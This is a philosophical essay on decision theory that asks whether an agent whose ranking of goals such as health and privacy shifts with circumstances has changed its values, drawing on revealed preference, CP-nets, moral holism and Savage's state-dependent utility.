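# Context-dependent rankings of values in rational agents, and whether they imply changing values

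## Preferences, choices and contexts: the terms of the question

An agent's ranking of values is context-dependent if it puts one good above another in some circumstances and below it in others. During a pandemic, for instance, a woman lets her city's health office track her phone so that it can warn people she has met. Two years later the same office asks for the same data to study seasonal flu, and she refuses. She ranked health above privacy during the pandemic but has since reversed that ranking. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they would choose if they were rational, usually gives an agent one ranking that stays the same as circumstances vary. Her reversal therefore raises the questions of whether a single rational ranking can account for both choices, and whether her values changed or she applied the same values to a different situation.

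Whether she was rational and whether her values changed are separate questions. Hausman (2023) points out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that changing one's preferences is not in itself irrational. She might have been rational on both occasions and still have come to care about different things.

### Options, outcomes and utility

An example from Hausman illustrates the basic terms. Amy meets a lost dog. She can approach it, hoping to return it to its owner, or walk on. These are her *options*. What happens if she approaches depends on the dog's temper, which she neither controls nor knows. The dog may let her take it home, run off, or bite her and then run off. Each temper the dog might have is a *state of the world*. An *outcome* is what an option leads to in a given state, such as Amy approaching and getting bitten.

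A *preference relation* orders options or outcomes. Amy ranks x at least as high as y if she prefers x or does not mind which she gets. Economists ordinarily require the order to be complete (of any two items, she ranks at least one as high as the other) and transitive (if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then she ranks x at least as high as z). A *utility function* represents such an order with numbers, giving higher numbers to what she prefers. Hausman pictures someone writing her alternatives on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row, and then numbering the rows in any way that gives higher rows higher numbers. The numbers represent only the order. Utility in this sense is not pleasure, or a further good that people seek in addition to health and privacy.

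Since Amy does not know the dog's temper, she has to weigh each outcome by how likely she thinks it is. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hausman has her put the probability of returning the dog at 0.6, of its running off without biting at 0.3, and of a bite at 0.1. Suppose that her utilities for these outcomes are 10, 0 and −50, and that walking on is worth 0. Approaching then has an expected utility of

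0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = 1,

so she should approach. If she minded a bite more, at −80, the sum would be −2 and she should walk on. Here the numbers have to carry more than an order, because the distances between them now matter. Only the zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

In this scheme, health and privacy are respects in which the woman with the phone compares outcomes, not options or outcomes themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a ranking in one respect a *partial* preference and a ranking with everything taken into account a *total* preference. Saying that she "puts health above privacy" is therefore shorthand for saying that she has a total preference for an outcome that is better for health and worse for privacy over one that is the other way round. The shorthand leaves out how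 much health she got for how much privacy, so it can reverse without her ranking of outcomes reversing.

### When choices fit a single ranking

Suppose that an observer has only someone's choices to go on. A *choice function* C records them: for each set K of available options (a *menu*), C(K) is the option the agent picks, or the several options if they tie. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, set out the standard test of whether one ranking lies behind such a record. A preference relation ≿ *rationalises* the choice function if, for every menu K,

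C(K) = {x in K : x ≿ y for every y in K}.

In words, the agent always picks whatever that one relation puts at the top of the menu.

In their fruit example, someone who picks the apple from every menu that has one, and the banana from {banana, coconut}, fits the ranking apple, banana, coconut. But no ranking fits an agent who picks the apple from {apple, banana, coconut} and the banana from {apple, banana}. The first choice requires the apple to rank at least as high as both other fruits, so the agent would also have to pick the apple from the pair, alone or tied with the banana, but it picks only the banana.

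This agent violates the *Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. Under the axiom, an agent that picks x from a menu that also contains y never picks y and leaves x from any menu that contains both. Hausman discusses the theorem that makes the axiom important. If an agent's choices satisfy the axiom, and the menus include every pair and every trio of options, then an observer can construct a complete and transitive ranking from the choices, and the agent chooses as if following that ranking.

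The woman with the phone breaches the axiom if her menu was {share, withhold} both times. A choice function defined on menus alone cannot represent her choices, since it allows only one entry for {share, withhold}. Dietrich and List therefore widen the notion of a *context* to mean a menu together with other features of the setting, such as which option is the default, what music is playing, or whether the agent is sober. Two contexts can then offer the same options, and an agent with a single ranking of those options would have to choose alike in both.

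But the hypothesis of a single ranking can be refuted only once someone has fixed what the options are, as Dietrich and List mention almost in passing. If "share during a pandemic" and "share during a flu season" count as two options, her two menus have nothing in common, so no breach is possible. There is an ordinary reason to count that way. Hausman reports that he has no preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer as such, because it depends on the hour, the food and the weather. He instead ranks something like coffee at seven in the morning with cereal against beer at seven in the morning with cereal. But distinguishing options finely enough can make any breach disappear, so something has to limit how finely they are distinguished.

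Time complicates the test further, because the axiom applies to choices that come from one set of tastes, and tastes can change. If someone chooses an apple over a banana on Monday and a banana over an apple on Friday, she may be inconsistent, she may not care which she gets, or she may like apples less than she did. Hausman asks how anyone could tell these apart from choices alone, and it is hard to see how two choices would be enough.

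### Two readings of "preference"

How to interpret such a record depends on what a preference is. Behaviourists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices. Samuelson began this programme, *revealed preference theory*, in 1938 to rid economics of unobservable states. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, separate two claims that are often combined under Samuelson's label. The first is that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the second is that preferences are nothing beyond choices. A mentalist can accept the first, much as a physicist who sees only trails in a cloud chamber can believe in electrons.

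The usual argument against defining preferences as choices is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the agent believed. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could still have eloped with her, so if choice defines preference, he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. Hausman takes this to refute the definition. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, makes the same point with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado, and anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Beck also argues that economists use preferences to explain choices, and that the definition would make these explanations circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she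 chose it".

Behaviourists have an answer to the point about belief. As Beck reports her view, Thoma would describe the options as the agent believes them to be and include any perceived feature of the situation that affects the agent's choice, but leave out motives. This works well enough for the wasabi case. In the case of the woman with the phone, the pandemic affected her choice, so "during a pandemic" goes into the description, and her choices then form one consistent pattern. But they do so whether she reasoned from constant concerns to a different conclusion or stopped caring about her privacy for a while. An observer who follows Thoma's rule cannot ask which of these happened, so the question about changing values needs the mentalist reading.

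Dietrich and List argue for that reading from cases where several explanations fit the same choices. A dinner guest takes a smaller apple than he would at home. He may be following a norm of politeness, seeking his host's esteem, or acting on some intricate preference over apples in company. Depending on which explanation is true, he would reason differently, give a different honest answer if asked, and perhaps act differently in settings where nobody has yet observed him. Beck illustrates this last difference with an example, again adapted from Thoma. An agent drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to keep her nerves down. An observer who sees only the ordinary days can assign her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. That function fits every choice observed so far, but it misdescribes what produces those choices and will predict the wrong drink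 before the first important meeting.

Some philosophers think the two readings are closer than this suggests. Dietrich and List draw on *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays in moving the agent to act. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, objects that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about dispositions, that is, about which inputs lead to which outputs. Even if they do, a disposition also covers choices the agent never had occasion to make. So on Clarke's view too, something underlies the few recorded choices, and it may or may not have changed.

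### Fundamental and derived preferences

An agent's preferences can change without its values changing. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of being offered a choice between two lottery tickets. Presumably you do not care which one you get. Then you learn that one of them is this week's winner, and you prefer that one. You wanted a winning ticket all along, and your ranking changed only because you learned which ticket it was.

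You prefer the left ticket because you prefer winning to losing and believe that the left ticket will win, so this preference is *derived*. A *fundamental* preference does not derive from other preferences and beliefs in this way. If someone keeps asking you to justify what you want, you reach a fundamental preference when you can only answer that you like one thing better than the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between changes of preference. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes it prevents cavities may well drop the preference if she stops believing this. A person can also grow tired of her favourite mustard without learning anything new.

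People differ in which of their preferences are fundamental, and their behavior may not reveal this. Strohmaier and Messerli describe two believers. One prefers to do good, and obeys God's commands because she thinks God commands the good. The other prefers to obey God, and does good because she thinks God commands it. The two will act alike as long as both hold that belief. If they lost it, they could begin to act differently without either having changed her values.

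A *change of values* is a change in at least one fundamental preference, including the gain or loss of one. A new derived preference is not enough. We can therefore infer very little from the woman's refusal in the flu season about whether her values changed. Her earlier preference for sharing the data was almost certainly derived, since it rested on a concern for health, a concern for privacy, and beliefs about the virus and about what the health office would do with data on her movements. A change in any of these could have reversed it.

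### What could lie behind one reversal

Her two choices are compatible with at least six different stories.

- The facts differ. Sharing the data prevented many infections in the pandemic and would prevent few in a flu season. She weighs health against privacy exactly as before and arrives at a different answer.
- The state of the world differs, and with it the worth of one and the same outcome. An identical gain in health may matter more to her in a year when she is ill herself.
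- The options differ. In the flu season the office also offers an anonymous questionnaire, and its presence on the menu turns her against handing over phone data, even though she never fills it in.
- The description differs. Officials spoke of "warning your contacts" the first time and of "location tracking" the second, for the same use of the same data.
- She attends to different things. In the pandemic her privacy never entered her head.
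- Her fundamental preferences differ. She cares more about privacy, relative to health, than she used to.

Several of these can be true at once. A pandemic raises the number of infections and changes how officials talk and what people think about, and living through one may change a person's values. So an observer who shows that the facts were different has found a sufficient explanation for her reversal, but has not ruled out that her values also changed.

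## Goal rankings that vary with the facts under one fixed utility function

Suppose the woman's values stayed the same and only the facts differed. Decision theorists can easily describe such a case because they attribute to her a ranking of fully described outcomes, not of goals such as health and privacy. A single ranking of outcomes can favour health in some circumstances and privacy in others.

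### Ranking outcomes and ranking goals

A full description of an outcome mentions everything the agent cares about that its choice might affect. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) show why this detail is needed, using a stock example from automated planning research in which a hungry monkey's goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many in which it has no bananas, so "bananas over no bananas" is a poor summary of its preferences.

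Comparisons between two goals are just as incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences considers someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. She may mean she would rather have only a dog than only a cat. If she already has a cat, she may mean she would rather have both than the cat alone. If she already has a dog, she may mean she would rather not add a cat. Each reading compares a different pair of outcomes, and she could accept one and reject another.

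An agent can have a ranking of goals that holds in all circumstances, but only if its ranking of outcomes has a special structure, *preferential independence*. An attribute, such as the amount of privacy or the kind of wine, is preferentially independent of the others if the agent's ranking of its levels does not depend on the levels of the others. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, state this as a condition on any two levels x₁ and x₂ of the attribute and any two settings y₁ and y₂ of everything else:

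(x₁, y₁) ≿ (x₂, y₁) if and only if (x₁, y₂) ≿ (x₂, y₂).

Completeness and transitivity do not imply independence. A diner might rank beef with red wine first, then fish with white, then beef with white, then fish with red. His ranking is complete and transitive, but he prefers red with beef and white with fish. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, expect most gourmets to be like him. They also report that almost everyone who studies choices between options with several attributes assumes independence anyway. An analyst can score each attribute separately and add up the scores only if independence holds, which makes the assumption convenient but is no reason to call the diner irrational.

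The condition can also hold for single attributes and fail for a group of them. The woman with the phone presumably prefers more health to less and more privacy to less, whatever else is true. But her ranking of combinations, such as good health with little privacy against poorer health with more, depends on the pandemic. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the independence of each attribute doesn't determine how such trade-offs are resolved. If she prefers a₁ to a₂ on one attribute and b₁ to b₂ on another, then getting both a₁ and b₁ is best and getting neither is worst, but either mixed outcome could rank above the other.

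### The health and privacy case

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, give a numerical example of a reversal like hers. They simulate agents that decide whether to wear masks and then justify their decisions to one another. Each agent has a weight for each value in each context, and the weights in a context add up to 1. In their example, an agent gives health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 in a pandemic, and health 0.4 and privacy 0.6 in normal times. Its total payoff is the weighted sum of its payoffs for each value.

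This looks like an agent with two utility functions that it swaps when a pandemic begins. But a single function can do the same work if it takes the state of the world, s, as one of its inputs:

U(h, p, s) = w(s) × h + (1 − w(s)) × p,

where w(s) is 0.6 in a pandemic and 0.4 otherwise. Let h be 1 if the agent secures its health and 0 if it does not, and let p do the same for privacy. Option A secures only health and option B secures only privacy, so their utilities are as follows.

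| | Pandemic | Normal times |
|---|---|---|
| A (health only) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B (privacy only) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent may not know which state it is in. Let q be its credence, or degree of belief, that there is a pandemic. Then

EU(A) = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

EU(B) = 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.2q.

A has the higher expected utility exactly when q is above 0.5. An agent with a credence of 0.9 compares 0.58 with 0.42 and chooses health. When its credence has fallen to 0.1, the two figures change places and it chooses privacy. Every entry in the table is the same as before, and only q has moved. Two agents with this table could also disagree on the same day because they had read different newspapers. (The sums treat a unit of utility in a pandemic as equal to a unit in normal times, which is a substantial assumption.)

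Whether a drop in the weight on health from 0.6 to 0.4 is a change in how much the agent cares about health depends on what she previously preferred for the other state. If the woman already preferred, during the pandemic, not to share her data in an ordinary flu season, then her table is the same and she is now using a different column of it. If she preferred then to share in flu seasons too, and now refuses with the same beliefs about flu, the table itself has changed. Her two actual choices are consistent with both possibilities.

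### Satiation

An agent's circumstances include what it already has, so its ranking of goals can reverse when only its possessions change. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine someone who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. She would choose three pairs of trousers over three jackets if her wardrobe were empty, but would choose the jackets if she already had three pairs of trousers.

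A fixed utility function can lead her to either choice if the value of trousers levels off. Suppose three pairs are worth 5, six pairs 6, and three jackets 4, and her total utility is the value of her trousers plus the value of her jackets. If she owns nothing, three pairs of trousers would give her 5 and three jackets 4, so she takes the trousers. If she already owns three pairs, three more would bring her total to 6 and three jackets would bring it to 9, so she takes the jackets. Only her ranking of the additions has reversed. Preferential independence still holds, because she prefers more trousers to fewer however many jackets she owns.

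The same could be true of health and privacy. If the woman gave up most of her privacy during the pandemic, she might guard the rest more closely than she had guarded what she gave up. She would then refuse the second request even if flu were as dangerous as the pandemic had been.

A taste for variety is similar, except that independence fails. In another of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, you prefer pizza to steak, but if you eat pizza today, you would rather have steak tomorrow. An observer who records one dinner at a time sees you choose pizza on Monday and steak on Tuesday. If you already ranked the two-day menu (pizza, steak) above (pizza, pizza) on Monday, your tastes did not change. If on Monday you would have chosen pizza for both nights, your ranking of menus did change, though perhaps only because you learned how dull the second pizza would be.

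### Conditional preferences and "other things equal"

People usually express preferences through remarks such as "I like white wine with fish" rather than by ranking complete outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues devised *conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets, to derive rankings of outcomes from such remarks. A CP-net has a node for each attribute, and an arrow runs from one attribute to another if the first affects the agent's preferences about the second. A table at each node gives the agent's ranking of the options for that attribute under every setting of the attributes that point to it.

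In their smallest example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. He prefers white wine if the soup is fish and red wine if it is vegetable, so an arrow runs from soup to wine. With fish soup fixed, white beats red. With red wine fixed, fish soup beats vegetable soup. With vegetable soup fixed, red beats white. Put together, these comparisons order all four dinners:

fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ vegetable and red ≻ vegetable and white,

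where ≻ means that the diner strictly prefers the dinner on the left. No other ranking fits what he said. It places white above red in one pair of dinners and red above white in another, and it is still one ranking. It also commits him to something he never mentioned, that getting the soup he likes matters more than getting the wine that goes with it.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one ranking fits every CP-net whose arrows do not form a loop. To construct such a ranking, they start with an attribute that has no arrows leading to it and place every outcome that has its best level above every outcome that has its second-best level, and so on down. They then order the outcomes within each group by the remaining attributes in the same way, using the preferences that apply at that level. An agent can therefore have any number of preferences that reverse with circumstances and still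 fit a single ranking, as long as the dependencies do not form a loop. If they do, the preferences may or may not be consistent.

The woman's case has the same structure as the dinner. Let the first attribute be whether there is a pandemic and the second be which good she secures. She prefers a year without a pandemic, and she prefers health in a pandemic and privacy otherwise. Her ranking is then

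normal and privacy ≻ normal and health ≻ pandemic and health ≻ pandemic and privacy.

The earlier table does not quite match this order, since it gives 0.6 to both the first and third outcomes. It left out that a pandemic is bad in itself. Subtracting 1 from both pandemic entries corrects the order. This lowers both expected utilities by q, so her choice between A and B stays the same.

Statements about goals can sound harmless and still be inconsistent. Suppose a second diner wants his wine to match his soup, as before, but does not mind which soup he gets, other things equal. Then he prefers fish and white to fish and red. He ranks fish and red level with vegetable and red, prefers vegetable and red to vegetable and white, and ranks vegetable and white level with fish and white. So he prefers fish and white to itself. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that nobody with these preferences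 about wine can be indifferent about the soup, other things equal. The diner may well have a sensible ranking, with the two matched dinners level at the top and the two mismatched ones level at the bottom. But then he does mind which soup he gets, because with white wine he prefers fish.

"Other things equal" therefore has a definite meaning. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that it was better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price, not that any round table was better than any square one. Wellman and Doyle similarly define a proposition as a goal for an agent if, with everything else fixed, the agent ranks outcomes in which it is true at least as high as those in which it is false. Under this definition, other circumstances can make a goal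 irrelevant but can never reverse it. Securing health at the expense of privacy is therefore a goal for the woman only if she adds "in a pandemic".

### Looking for a deeper goal

Wellman and Doyle discuss a person who prefers to wear a raincoat when he is out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise, so neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal of his. They suggest several repairs. He could restrict the goal to outcomes in which he is out in the rain, build the condition into the goal by aiming to be either out of the rain or in a raincoat, or replace the goal with "I am dry", which they call a deeper expression of his preference. The first two repairs restate the reversal, but the third explains it by deriving his preference about raincoats from a more fundamental one about staying dry.

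Decision analysts often take a reversal as a sign that such an explanation exists. Keeney (1981) recommends finding out why preferences about one attribute depend on another, then splitting or replacing the attributes to reduce this dependence. According to his book *Value-Focused Thinking*, when independence fails, someone has generally overlooked a fundamental objective or mistaken a means for an end.

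This diagnosis fits the woman well. Suppose her utility is the number of infections she helps prevent, plus 10 if she keeps her movements private. If sharing her data prevents 30 infections in the pandemic, she shares, because 30 is more than 10. If it prevents 3 in a flu season, she refuses. The weights are now constant and independence holds, yet she still reverses her choice. On this account, the weight on health appeared to fall because "secures health" counted as one unit in both years, although it stood for ten times as many infections in the first. *Value-Focused Thinking* warns about weights of this kind. It makes no sense to call saving lives five times as important as saving money, but it does make sense to say that preventing one death is worth as much as saving five million dollars.

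The search for a deeper goal does not always succeed so well. Anyone can check whether a man is dry without asking what he thinks of raincoats. The gourmet's deeper goal would have to be something like harmony between the dish and the wine, and perhaps the only way to measure harmony is to ask him which wine he prefers with which dish. Adding this goal would restore independence without explaining his choices, and the same method, taken far enough, would make any choices look consistent. His conditional preference may simply be fundamental. Even so, he has the same conditional preference whether he orders beef or fish, so his values do not change between courses.

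### Holism about reasons

Moral philosophers have had a similar dispute about reasons, the considerations that count for or against an act or a belief. According to Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), Jonathan Dancy defends *holism*, the view that a reason in one context can be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Normally, the fact that something looks red to you is a reason to believe that it is red. But if you believe you have taken the drug, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no reason, not even an outweighed one, to believe that it is red.

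Context can also change a reason's weight without reversing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates Dancy's terms with a funny remark. That a remark is funny can be a reason to make it. An audience that will appreciate the joke *enables* this reason, an unduly sombre mood *intensifies* it, and the remark's offensiveness may *defeat* it, so that the humour no longer counts in favour of making the remark. In these terms, a pandemic intensifies the woman's health-related reason for sharing her data. Rain has a greater effect for the man with the raincoat, since it turns a reason against wearing one into a reason for wearing one.

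Dancy's opponents reply that he has mistaken part of a reason for the whole. Suppose that a promise gives you no reason to act if what you promised was immoral. Then your reason in ordinary cases is that you promised *and* the act is not immoral. If promises made under duress do not count either, you add that nobody forced you. Once the description is complete, the reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. Dancy answers that these additions do not themselves count in favour of the act. The absence of duress, for example, only allows the promise to count in favour of it. Another worry is that these whole reasons become so large that the same one would hardly ever occur twice, and it is doubtful that people act for reasons of that size.

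Other critics concede that many reasons vary but insist on a constant core. W. D. Ross separated basic duties, such as keeping promises, from the duties that derive from them. A father may have a reason to go to London one day, because his son expects him there, and lack that reason on another day, while his duty to keep his word stays the same. Roger Crisp, in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples all concern reasons that are not ultimate. He thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Garrett Cullity, in his part of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), takes a middle position, on which some considerations vary in whether they count for or against an act and others do not. Holists do have counterexamples to some proposed members of the core. For instance, they say that wiping a torturer's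 brow would be considerate but that this is no reason to do it.

The holists are right about the considerations that people ordinarily cite, and the drug example is persuasive. But further beliefs fully explain that example, much as the aim of staying dry explains taking a raincoat, so it leaves open whether ultimate reasons vary. The torturer example bears more directly on that question, but it will convince only those who already agree that consideration for the torturer counts for nothing.

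The appeal to whole reasons is safe but achieves little. Most people on both sides accept that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, so a sufficiently complete description of a case always fixes the verdict. Both sides also agree that such generalisations are too long, and too full of irrelevant detail, to count as moral principles. Much the same is true of utility functions. As Bouyssou and Pirlot note, any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes has a numerical representation. Finding a constant function behind varying goals therefore reveals something about the agent only if the function is simple enough to predict choices not yet observed.

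Dancy argues from holism that moral thought does not depend on principles, but the health and privacy case counts against him. The weight on health varies with context, as a holist would expect, but the rule w(s) fixes that weight in each context. McKeever and Ridge find the same combination in Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when the act is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such rule holds only by a "cosmic accident". Selim Berker separately objects that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, as he takes Dancy's side to believe, it is unclear what it means for any one reason to count in favour of an act.

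Holism gives no grounds for thinking that values change from one context to the next, whoever is right about principles. Suppose someone thinks that a joke's being funny counts in favor of telling it at a party and against telling it at a funeral. They hold this same view at both events, and could have stated it the day before.

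## Utility that depends on the state of the world

The woman's utility function depended on the state of the world: securing her health was worth 0.6 in a pandemic and 0.4 in normal times. The most influential theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, excludes functions like hers. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between uncertain options meet certain conditions, an observer can work out from them how likely the agent thinks each event is and how much it values each outcome. Two of these conditions require that the state affects only what the agent gets, not how the agent values it. Later writers found that even when an agent's choices satisfy both conditions, an observer cannot tell how much of a choice is due to belief and how much to value.

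### Savage's framework

Savage starts with a set S of states and a set X of outcomes. An option (he calls it an *act*) is a function from states to outcomes, which lists what the agent would get in each state. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains tomorrow. The agent ranks every option, including *constant* options, which give the same outcome in every state. The option xEy gives outcome x if the event E occurs and outcome y if it does not. If the agent prefers x to y, xEy is a bet on E.

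If the ranking satisfies Savage's postulates, there is a utility function u and a probability function p such that, for any options f and g,

f ≿ g if and only if Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all states. (Savage's own version has infinitely many states and uses integrals.) The input of u is the outcome alone.

Several of the postulates go back to an informal idea, the *sure-thing principle*. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote Savage's original example. A businessman is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Under one of these postulates, P2, if two options differ only in what they give when an event E occurs, the agent's ranking of them does not depend on what they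 both give when E does not occur. This makes it possible to speak of an agent's preference *given* E.

The next postulate, P3, links preferences given an event to preferences overall. For all outcomes x and y, every option h, and every event E that is not null,

x ≿ y if and only if xEh ≿ yEh.

An event is *null* if the agent never cares what it would get in that event. So if an agent prefers $100 to nothing, P3 requires it to have that preference given any event that is not null. The woman violates P3 because, with a credence of 0.9 in a pandemic, she prefers health in every state to privacy in every state (expected utilities of 0.58 and 0.42), but given normal times she prefers privacy.

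P4 concerns bets. For all outcomes with x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, and all events E and E′,

xEy ≿ xE′y if and only if x′Ey′ ≿ x′E′y′.

In Savage's theory, an agent that would rather win $100 on rain than on snow must also prefer to bet on rain when the prize is $5 or a bicycle. Savage needs this requirement because he defines an agent as considering rain more likely than snow if it would rather bet on rain, and that definition works only if the preference doesn't depend on the prize.

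P3 requires constant tastes: the agent must rank outcomes in the same order whatever happens. P4 requires a constant attitude to risk. Someone whose utility for x dollars is √x finds $25 for certain as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, while someone whose utility is x would want $50. Savage's theory allows an agent to have either utility function, but not one if it rains and the other if it snows. His theory was already more general than that of his predecessor Bruno de Finetti, who could infer beliefs from bets only for agents who were neutral about risk.

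Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, denies that rationality requires such constancy. He grants that P4 is a consistency condition, but one that concerns Savage's technique for measuring beliefs, and rationality doesn't oblige agents to make their beliefs easy to measure. He suggests that P3 resembles the principle that a group may prefer x to y only if all its members do. This is far less plausible than the converse, that a group should prefer x to y if all its members do, which hardly anyone disputes.

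One argument for P3 is that Baccelli and Hartmann prove it equivalent, for complete and transitive rankings, to a rule that looks undeniable. Roughly, if one option gives at least as good an outcome as another in every event, the agent should rank it at least as high. But because the rule compares outcomes by the agent's overall ranking, it can give absurd results. Suppose a man prefers an umbrella to sunglasses because he expects rain. Option f gives him an umbrella if it is sunny and sunglasses if it rains, and option g gives him sunglasses in either case. On a sunny day f gives him the item he ranks higher overall, and on a rainy day the options tie, so by the rule he should prefer f. But f gives him the wrong item whatever the weather. The rule is compelling only if "at least as good" means at least as good in the event in question, and P3 does not follow from that version. Baccelli and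 Hartmann consider it debatable whether rationality requires P3.

### Four versions of Mr Smith

The standard example goes back to a letter Robert Aumann wrote to Leonard Savage on 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze published in a 1987 book of essays. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure. Mrs Smith wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer his beliefs from bets of up to $100.

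If she lives, $x is worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways in which he might value money if she dies.

| Mr Smith, if she dies | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent probability |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Less likely than the impossible |
| Devastated | a constant, c | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

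The cautious Mr Smith would drop his ambitious plans without his wife's support and take fewer risks. Suppose he gives a probability of 1/10 to a quick recovery, in which the operation succeeds and she is home within two days. A bet of $100 on the quick recovery is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him, and a bet of $100 on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5, so he prefers to bet on the quick recovery. At stakes of $9, the first bet is worth 1/10 × 9 = 0.9 and the second is worth 1/2 × √9 = 1.5, so he prefers to bet on her death. P4 fails because his preference between the bets depends on the stakes. By Savage's definition, he considers the quick recovery both more and less likely than her death, although his actual probabilities are definite.

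The ascetic Mr Smith would devote himself to prayer, and money would be a burden to him. Overall he prefers $1 to nothing, because 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 is above zero. Given that she dies, he prefers nothing, so P3 fails. But P4 holds. For any event E, let m(E) be the probability that E occurs and she lives, minus the probability that E occurs and she dies. A bet that pays x if E occurs and y otherwise is worth

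(x − y) m(E) + y/3,

so he always prefers to bet on the event with the higher m, whatever the stakes. His bets therefore put events in a consistent order. But m is −1/3 for her death and 0 for an event that cannot happen, so he would rather bet on the impossible than on her death. Baccelli had not seen anyone point out before that P3 can fail while P4 holds. He suspects that theorists had little interest in people who want less money.

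If his wife died, Mr Smith would be so devastated that no sum of money would matter to him. A $1 bet on her death is therefore worth the same to him as a $1 bet on something impossible. This makes her death a null event, which has a probability of zero in Savage's theorem, so a decision theorist would report that Mr Smith is certain she will survive, when he thinks she is no more likely to survive than to die. Baccelli compares him to a political expert who believes that a candidate will win, but loathes that candidate so much that money would mean nothing to her after the victory. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would conclude that she gave the candidate no chance.

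If his wife died, the downhearted Mr Smith would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. He gives her an even chance of surviving, so a bet that pays $x if she lives and $y if she dies is worth x/2 + y/4 to him. A man who values money equally in both events but puts her chance of survival at 2/3 would make all the same bets, because his expected utility is 2x/3 + y/3, which is 4/3 times Mr Smith's.

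The cautious and the ascetic Mr Smith each breach a postulate, so an observer would at least notice something odd. The devastated and the downhearted Mr Smith satisfy every postulate, so Mrs Smith would get the wrong answer about them and have no reason to doubt it.

The utilities in the table describe how Mr Smith values money in each event while he is placing the bets, so they do not imply that his values will change if his wife dies. Baccelli remarks that the story could also take place in a waiting room after the operation, before Mr Smith has heard the result. He would have the same two utility functions for money as before the operation, and would only learn from the news which one applies. State-dependent utility is therefore compatible with values that never change, although Mr Smith's values might also change in ways he did not foresee.

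### Why choices do not separate belief from value

The downhearted Mr Smith is an instance of a general result, which Baccelli credits to the economist Edi Karni among others. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with probabilities p(s) and utilities u(x, s). Pick any positive number a(s) for each state. Divide the utilities in each state by that number, multiply the state's probability by it, and rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1:

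w(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s),

r(s) = p(s) a(s) / Σ p(t) a(t),

where the sum runs over all states t. When an observer multiplies r(s) by w(x, s), the number a(s) cancels. What remains is p(s) u(x, s) divided by a sum that is the same for every option. All expected utilities change in the same proportion, so their order stays the same and so do all the agent's choices. For Mr Smith, let a be 1 if his wife lives and 1/2 if she dies. His utilities become x in both events, and his probabilities change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3.

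An observer can attribute to Mr Smith any probability of his wife's survival strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing different utilities for him. The probability in Savage's theorem is unique only if utility is assumed to be the same in every state, though textbooks describe it as unique. Karni calls this assumption a convention, because no choice could confirm or refute it. Baccelli thinks the only safe conclusion about belief is that an agent who cares what it gets in an event gives that event a probability above zero.

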